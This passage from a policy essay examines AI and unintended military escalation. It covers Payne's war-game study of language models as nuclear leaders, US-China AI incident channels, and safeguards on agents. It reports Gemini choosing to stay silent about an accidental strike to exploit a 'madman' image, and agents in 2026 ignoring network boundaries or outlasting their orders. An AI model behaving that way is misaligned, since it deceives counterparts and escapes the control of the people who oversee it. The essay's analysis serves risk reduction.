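The most detailed experiment so far used newer models and much longer games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

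Each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Nine games had a 40-turn limit that the scenarios did not present as a deadline. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

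| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Share of its games in which it reached the level of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The wins exclude the games that models played against themselves.

News reports have disagreed about the study's best-known figure, 95%, perhaps because Payne uses it for two different results. In 95% of games (20 of 21), at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. In 95% of games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The first figure may overstate how often anyone used a nuclear weapon, because it counts every action at or above that level, including two higher options that are only threats to destroy cities.

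The 86% figure is the share of games with at least one accident, and it reflects how often the models chose nuclear-level actions. It doesn't measure a tendency to make mistakes, because the game's rules produced the accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5, 10 or 15% chance of replacing it with something one to three steps more extreme, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions that had a following turn, or about 13 per game. With 13 such actions, a 10% chance each time produces at least one accident in 75% of games, and a 15% chance does so in 88%.

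An accidental escalation is more dangerous the closer a government already is to all-out nuclear war. Such a war occurred three times, and Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme and an accident escalated it to all-out war. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had ordered nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the program turned these into an attack on cities. An accident of three steps would turn the mildest nuclear signal into a threat against enemy forces, but from GPT-5.2's position the same accident destroyed the other country.

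Only the side that had an accident knew it was accidental. That side could say so publicly, but some models saw an advantage in keeping quiet. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its opponent now probably thought it more reckless than it was, and added, "I will leverage this 'madman' perception to solidify my territorial gains." An adviser that reasoned this way would recommend silence when an explanation might end the crisis.

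### How the rules encouraged escalation

The scoring gave the models a good reason to escalate. In each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points won the game. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had reached the level of nuclear use, so a side that wanted its strongest threats to count had a reason to reach that level first. Combat wore down both sides' forces, but all-out nuclear war ended the game for both sides only if they chose it in the same turn, so a model could destroy its opponent's capital and win.

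Some of the scenarios pushed the models in the same direction. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, they read that all options "must be considered" when the alternative was the destruction of the nation. Payne is open about these choices and calls the scenarios deliberately artificial.

The game's design weakens one of Payne's more alarming findings, that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list of actions. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the game was about territory, and conceding would have lost them some.

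The rules cannot explain the differences between the models, though, because all three played under the same ones. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, and it lost every such game against another model. With deadlines, it reached the level of nuclear use in all eight of its games and won six. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 was bluffing, just before GPT-5.2 launched the attack that destroyed Gemini. Payne admits he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effects of the rest of the scenarios, since the games with deadlines also had higher stakes.

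Claude behaved most cautiously in the scenario that invited a first strike. When it was told that an enemy attack was imminent, it wrote that the intelligence had "significant gaps" and that acting on it could itself cause a war. It opened by returning its forces to their starting positions and eventually won. The officers handling the ship report needed to do something similar. But across the tournament Claude was the model most likely to reach the level of nuclear use, so one cautious answer doesn't reliably predict what a model will recommend next time.

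### What can such games show about governments?

In the war games that Schneider and colleagues ran with human teams, 9% of the severe scenarios involved nuclear weapons. This figure can't be compared directly with Payne's 95%, because the human teams wrote a plan in response to a scenario, while the models fought for territory over an average of about 16 turns. Nobody has yet published a comparison in which experts play Payne's game under the same rules, so no one can yet say how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game.

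Payne suggests that models might treat nuclear weapons more casually than people do because they do not feel the kind of fear that affected Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also suggests that they may do so because they learned from a large body of Cold War writing that discusses tactical nuclear weapons as usable. He adds that people's restraint might be weaker than it looks, because no government has yet faced the kind of pressure the scenarios describe. These ideas are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

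The games are more informative about the tools themselves. No government is known to let a language model choose its military actions, and Payne says that nobody proposes to let one make nuclear decisions. But officials may ask a model for options, and the wording of the question could change the answer. In one game Claude justified a threat against cities by citing its instruction that "this opportunity may not come again". An aide who includes a similar sentence in a request could get more aggressive advice, and the minister who reads that advice might never see the request.

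A government could test for this before a crisis by giving a model the same situation with and without a deadline, or with the two countries' names exchanged. Twenty-one games are too few for firm statistics. Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested, so an agency would have to repeat its tests whenever it changed models. Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues found in 2024 that models could also give substantially different answers when asked about the same crisis more than once, so a single reassuring test would not be enough.

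A crisis might also unfold differently if rival governments used the same model. Two copies of Claude escalated rapidly and finished their game in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond the mildest nuclear signal. The pairs played different scenarios, and only one game each, so the comparison is weak evidence. But there is no reason to assume that two AI advisers that reason alike will compromise more easily.

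Real advisers also work among other people. A general can object, a lawyer can ask for the source, and a president can ignore all of them. These checks make a government slower and usually safer than a model acting alone, but they work less well if these people have all consulted the same chatbot.

The war games also don't test for the kind of failure that CNN described, in which an analyst's chatbot got a fact wrong and officers responded much as they would have if the report had been true. As far as CNN's account shows, the chatbot did not recommend boarding the ship. Payne gave his models an account of the crisis and studied what they chose to do about it, so a model could show restraint in every game and still misread a cargo manifest.

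## Which safeguards could stop an unintended escalation?

American officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship by examining an intelligence report more closely, which required no agreement with China and no new technology. Most proposed safeguards are more elaborate. Some would keep an agent out of the wrong network, some would help the victim understand what it has found, and others would slow the response. A measure that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another. A hotline can't keep an agent out of a satellite ground station, but a message sent over it might persuade the other government to wait for an explanation.

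### Hotlines, rules at sea and shared screens

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach Kennedy. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line the following year. It carried typed messages instead of voice calls, which gave leaders time to think and translators time to translate accurately. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Washington used the line during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation.

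An owner of AI agents might need to send a message similar to one President Johnson sent Moscow over the hotline in 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft to help. Johnson explained what the aircraft were for so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. He could do this because the navy knew where its aircraft were and why it had sent them. In most of the agent incidents of 2026, the owners took weeks to learn that something had happened that they needed to explain.

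In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which operate around the clock to exchange standard arms-control notices. Since 2013 they have also handled messages about cyber crises. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, says the short, fixed format is useful because governments have to work out in advance what they would report and who would report it.

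The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement was meant to prevent dangerous encounters before they could escalate. American and Soviet crews had been harassing each other for years, and some ships had collided. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other, and to signal their intentions when close. Their officers also met privately every year to review complaints. Sean Lynn-Jones, a security scholar, judged it a "quiet success" in 1985. But the agreement left out submerged submarines, which both navies wanted to keep secret, and American and Russian submarines collided in 1992 and 1993.

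At the end of 1999, the United States and Russia tried sharing information directly. Officials feared that computers would misread the year 2000 and produce false missile warnings, so about twenty Russian officers came to a temporary centre in Colorado to watch American warning data alongside American officers. Over the New Year they saw short-range missiles that Russia had fired at Chechnya, and nobody mistook them for anything else. The centre closed in January. That June, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent one in Moscow, but it never opened.

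A shared centre of this kind provides a second source of information, which helped in 1979 and was missing in the Gulf of Tonkin. The temporary centre was politically easy because neither government had caused the computer problem and both knew when it might occur. Cooperating over a stray AI agent would be harder, because its owner may be embarrassed and nobody would know the date in advance. Governments can also abandon such arrangements. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

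### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The idea of an AI hotline between Washington and Beijing dates to talks in California in 2023. The first formal meeting, in Switzerland in 2024, disappointed the Americans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic concern and wanted to discuss American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally regards American proposals to limit a technology as a trap. Interest revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

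On 25 September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to begin a regular dialogue, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House document did not name the offices that would run the channel or the incidents that would trigger a message, according to Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site.

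Progress since then has been slow. In the second week of November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced an understanding about human control of military AI. As far as is publicly known, neither government had said by the end of November that the channel was open.

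The two governments also have to decide what counts as an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests a threshold low enough that an agent's unauthorised access to a website in the other country could trigger a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

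A low threshold could produce many notices. OpenAI alone has warned more than 100 organisations about its agents. Officials who receive notices every day may stop reading them carefully. Chan's threshold would produce fewer notices, so officials would pay attention to them, but B might find A's agent in its power grid before the agent had done any harm and hear nothing from A. One compromise would be a high threshold for most networks and a much lower one for anything connected to nuclear forces. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

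A second difficulty is that companies hold much of the information. Al-Sayed points out that the 1987 centres carry news of governments' own actions, whereas private firms develop the most advanced AI. No American federal law requires these firms to report safety incidents to the government, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian commentary. The voluntary accord that several of them signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadlines. The main American agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but has divided AI supervision among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff.

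So the channel's usefulness depends on domestic reporting rules. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach almost a month after recording it, and a hotline between the two governments would not have shortened that delay. Triolo thinks both countries need to require companies to report serious incidents at home before the governments can agree on what to tell each other. He adds that the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A government might withhold a report that an agent has escaped because the report would also reveal something about what the agent can do.

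### When nobody answers

A working hotline is no use if the other side refuses to talk. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, but China declined. American officials had also struggled to reach Chinese officials by phone after the 2001 collision between the spy plane and the fighter. In April 2023, North Korea stopped answering South Korea's daily calls on their military and liaison lines.

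Governments also cut off regular talks to show displeasure. The United States and China have had an agreement on safety at sea and in the air since 1998. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, meetings under it stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. An accident at sea would have been especially dangerous during those roughly 20 months.

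Contacts between the Chinese and US militaries have improved. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, Chinese state media, 2026) reports that the two sides discussed crisis communication in Washington in early November and safety at sea in Shanghai later that month. But BOL News notes that experts question how well the existing military communication line would work in a fast-moving crisis.

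A state may stay silent for reasons other than hostility. A Chinese officer, for example, may need permission from the top of the Communist Party before saying anything, and the party's leaders may still be finding out what happened. A written notice avoids part of this problem because it can help even if nobody replies. If state A tells state B in writing that one of A's agents is acting in ways A didn't intend, and lists the affected machines, B's engineers can start work while B's leaders decide whether to speak to A.

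### Limits on targets and authority

Other agreements are meant to prevent the dangerous act itself. In Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese and American experts had already agreed on this aim in an unofficial dialogue, according to a transcript from Brookings (2025). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the statement as a mutual declaration rather than a formal agreement.

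The statement addresses a real danger, but one that both governments already wanted to avoid. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not an algorithm that reports a false missile launch, a chatbot that misreads a cargo manifest, or an agent that enters a missile-warning network by accident. In each case, a human would still decide whether to launch, but the AI would have distorted or destroyed information they needed.

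The main rule on infrastructure is a United Nations norm from 2015. Experts from twenty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that a state should not carry out or knowingly support hacking that violates international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure. On 23 December 2015, the same day hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine, the General Assembly called on states to follow this and ten other voluntary norms.

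The norm covers only intentional damage, so it leaves out most routes to unintended escalation. Volt Typhoon's hidden access had not damaged anything, and any damage a stray agent causes is unintentional. A victim can still cite the norm as a shared standard in a complaint. Under another norm from the same list, states should help a country whose infrastructure is attacked from their territory, and a government could ask for that help without first proving who was responsible.

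The Brookings-Tsinghua proposals of September 2026 come from the same unofficial dialogue that discussed nuclear launches. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese view. According to The Jerusalem Post, Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed red lines to prevent AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own, with further protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposed a military hotline for telling the other side that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. BOL News reports that neither government has formally adopted any of these proposals.

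The option of saying "still under investigation" is useful because a government that must choose between silence and a full explanation will usually stay silent for too long, as OpenAI did with Australia. A provisional message gives the other side a reason to wait, although it will have little effect if every guilty government sends one too.

Sisson's rule would stop an agent from deciding to attack a warning network, but it would not have stopped the agent in the satellite scenario, which was there only to copy documents. To prevent that, governments would have to keep agents out of such networks entirely, even for spying. They would also have to name the networks, many of which a rival would want to attack in a conventional war. Naming them would help a careful opponent avoid them, but it would also help an aggressive opponent find targets.

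Jiang also proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, A might count a general's advance approval of a month-long campaign, while B counts only an officer's approval of each target. Both could truthfully claim to have kept humans in control, and B would feel cheated when A's agent entered a port that no officer had heard of.

The understanding reached in Shenzhen has the same weakness. By Bessent's account, the two leaders want a person to be involved in launching any major military operation, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control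 of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

The meanings of "major" and "involved" are also unclear. A cyber command might not consider an intrusion into a water company major. People were involved at every stage of the false report about the Chinese ship. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

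### An incidents agreement for machines

Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would create a forum where governments share information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning, and it could build on existing US-China talks about safety at sea. He expects it to reduce the risk that an accident with such a system leads to escalation.

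The comparison with the 1972 agreement works well for robot boats and drones. Both sides can see them, their encounters happen in known places, and crews can learn what a machine does when someone comes too close. An agent inside a computer network is more like the submerged submarines that the agreement left out, because its owner depends on secrecy and will not announce where it is.

The annual meetings might be easier to copy than the rules. Officers could describe the kinds of intrusion that had alarmed them in the past year without naming sources, which would make inadvertent escalation less likely. They might be reluctant to reveal what they had detected, and a hostile government could use what they disclosed to work out how far it can go. But the two navies faced the same risk at sea and kept meeting for the rest of the Cold War.

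### Limits a government can set by itself

Some safeguards need no agreement with a rival. The table lists the main ones and how each could fail.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Forced pause | An exchange that grows before anyone looks | The rival continues during the pause, or provokes one on purpose |
| Rate limit | Hundreds of acts within minutes | Commanders lift it in a crisis |
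| Recall and automatic expiry | An agent continuing after its orders have changed | Programs that it left behind keep working |
| Logs that the agent cannot reach | An owner who does not know what happened | Nobody has time to read them |
| High-level authorisation | A junior officer approving a dangerous target | The leader approves a goal without foreseeing the steps |
| Separate nuclear and conventional networks | A conventional intrusion reaching nuclear forces | Cost, delay and forgotten connections |
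| Checks on AI-assisted intelligence | A machine's error becoming a reason to act | The check relies on the same source |

The evidence for these safeguards comes mostly from outside war, as with the trading pause of 2010. A state can pause only its own agents, but it can make this less risky by restricting just their actions outside its network. An automated defence could keep blocking intruders on the state's own machines, but wait for a person's approval before probing or disabling anything abroad. The state would stay protected during the pause, and its rival would see no further provocation.

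Human approval has to be selective. If a command ran 200 agents that each acted once a minute and needed permission after every ten actions, supervisors would have to answer 20 requests a minute and would soon approve everything. They could keep up if agents could read files freely within an agreed network and needed approval only to enter a new network, change anything or switch anything off. Under this rule, the agent in the satellite scenario would have had to ask before moving from the company's network to the ground station's, but it would have asked only if it recognised the boundary. Some agents in 2026 missed or ignored such boundaries, so a separate program that the agent can't alter should enforce the limit.

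High-level authorisation works best for choosing targets. A president can't review every command an agent runs, but can forbid operations near missile-warning systems, as A's leaders could have done weeks before their agent got in. Leaders can also ask what an intrusion would look like to the victim, a question that an intelligence service eager for documents may not ask.

Separating nuclear from conventional networks is one of the few measures that would still help if the agent ignored all its instructions. An intrusion into a conventional network would then look conventional, so B's leaders would have less reason to fear for their nuclear forces. But the change would take many years and could require duplicate satellites and ground stations. The separation might also be incomplete, because engineers sometimes leave a connection open for maintenance. A government may also benefit from entanglement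 if an enemy hesitates to attack a satellite because it has a nuclear role.

The simplest safeguard for intelligence is to require that a person read the original evidence before anyone acts on an AI-assisted claim. Intelligence reports should also say which parts a model produced. A second check helps much more if it is independent. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors for unrelated reasons will both miss only 1% of them, but if they ask the same chatbot, they may miss the same errors, and up to 10% could get through.

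No safeguard design is completely secure against a capable agent, as OpenAI found when it tightened its rules in July 2026. These safeguards make accidents less likely, but a rival can't see most of them, so they do little to convince anyone that an incident was accidental.

### Why believe "our agent did that by mistake"?

A government will call its AI agent's action an accident whether the agent strayed or the government intended the action. Economists and political scientists call such a statement *cheap talk*, because a liar can make it as easily as an honest speaker. A *costly signal* is an action whose drawbacks are large enough, or of the right kind, to make a liar less willing to take it.

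*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this theory to the related problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One kind of signal it discusses is "tying hands", which exposes a state to a penalty only if it breaks its word. A public promise does this because breaking it damages the leader's reputation. Another kind is a sunk cost, which the state bears at the start whatever it does later.

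Suppose state B finds state A's AI agent in its power grid and thinks it equally likely that A planned the intrusion or that the agent got in by accident. A says it was an accident. If A would say this in either case, B's estimate should stay at 50%. B then asks A to explain how the agent got in and to hand over every password and hidden program. Suppose an innocent A would agree 60% of the time, because the answer would also reveal some of its spying methods, and a guilty A only 10% of the time, because it would lose the access it wanted. If A agrees, the chance that it was an accident rises to 86%. If A refuses, it falls to 31%, even though many innocent governments would refuse.

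This request both tests the claim and removes the danger. Other signals include paying for the damage, suspending the programme that ran the agent, and punishing those responsible, as India did after its stray missile. Suspension is the weakest signal because B could not check that A had really done it.

Even expensive signals may fail to convince a state that an attack was a mistake. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States apologised and said its planners had used outdated maps. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others, and the US government paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building. China publicly rejected the explanation, and many Chinese people still do not believe it.

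But relations recovered, and China did not retaliate with force. A government can accept an explanation it doesn't believe if the explanation and the payments let it end the dispute without looking weak. They can therefore help keep the peace even if B's leader privately suspects that A was lying, because the leader might still prefer settling the incident to going to war.

A record of restraint can also help. Patell and Guest cite research showing that it makes a state's reassurances more credible. For a state that uses AI agents, building this record would mean reporting the agents' small accidents when tensions are low, including ones the victim had not noticed. After several years of this, the state would be more likely to be believed in a crisis. But its reports would also have shown its rival how often its agents go wrong, which could lead to demands that it stop using them.

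Two other problems in their paper apply here. First, a state's intentions can change when officials change their minds or are replaced. Sullivan recalled urging Trump's incoming team to continue the AI talks with China, but said the team did not seem very interested. Second, rivals may not distinguish between a government and its companies. Patell and Guest cite a study that found Chinese military researchers treating the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI developer, as an extension of American state power. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might think Washington had sent it and was using the company as cover.

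### Proof, and the temptation to fake accidents

Records could help if the rival had reason to trust them. A could produce the agent's orders and logs, but B would suspect that A had written them after the incident. To address this, A could deposit a digital fingerprint of its records with a neutral body every day. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the records. It reveals nothing about their contents, but any later change to them would produce a different code. After an incident, A could show the relevant records to B, or to investigators both trusted, who could check them against the code.

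This would prove that nobody had altered the records since the deposit, but not that the agent had described its actions truthfully or that the records were complete. A could keep a second set of orders elsewhere. No government is publicly known to do this. An intelligence service would be very reluctant to start, although it might accept the arrangement for the few agents that work near nuclear systems.

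If governments too readily accept claims that an attack was an accident, they give each other a reason to fake accidents. Suppose an intrusion is worth 10 to state A, and A would lose 30 if state B retaliated, which B would do only if it judged the intrusion deliberate. If B accepts the excuse half the time, A's expected loss from retaliation is 15, so A should not intrude. If B accepts it 80% of the time, the expected loss is only 6, so A can expect to gain by intruding and claiming it was an accident.

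B can reduce this temptation by making A pay for accidents too. If A owes 12 in compensation and repairs even when B believes the attack was an accident, the expected loss at 80% rises to 15.6, which is more than A gains from the attack. Space law offers a precedent. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object must pay for damage it causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor crashed in northern Canada in 1978, Canada asked for about C$6 million. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981, without the two governments having to argue about intentions.

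Such a rule would also give states a reason to be careful with their agents. But the owner of an agent can keep quiet and hope the victim never finds out, whereas nobody could hide where the satellite came from. Few governments would report an incident themselves unless doing so made the payment much lower.

### Groups outside any agreement

Criminals and activists do not sign agreements and have no reputation with a foreign government to protect. Before the September summit, Bessent said that the two countries had discussed out-of-control agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48. Members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have also written about this in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*.

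A communication channel between governments can still help after such an attack. Suppose a gang in country A uses an agent to shut down a hospital in country B. B can ask A whether it knows the attackers, and A can cut off the servers they rented and share what it finds. If the gang has been useful to A, acting against it means giving up that benefit, so a quick and effective response is better evidence than a denial that A was not involved. The channel works best if the two governments have already used it for ordinary crime, because officials who have never worked together will find it hard to start during a crisis.

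It also depends on what each government can find out at home. If the gang ran the model on its own computers, there would be no company records to search. A's officials might then need weeks to find the gang, and until then they could tell B only that they were looking.
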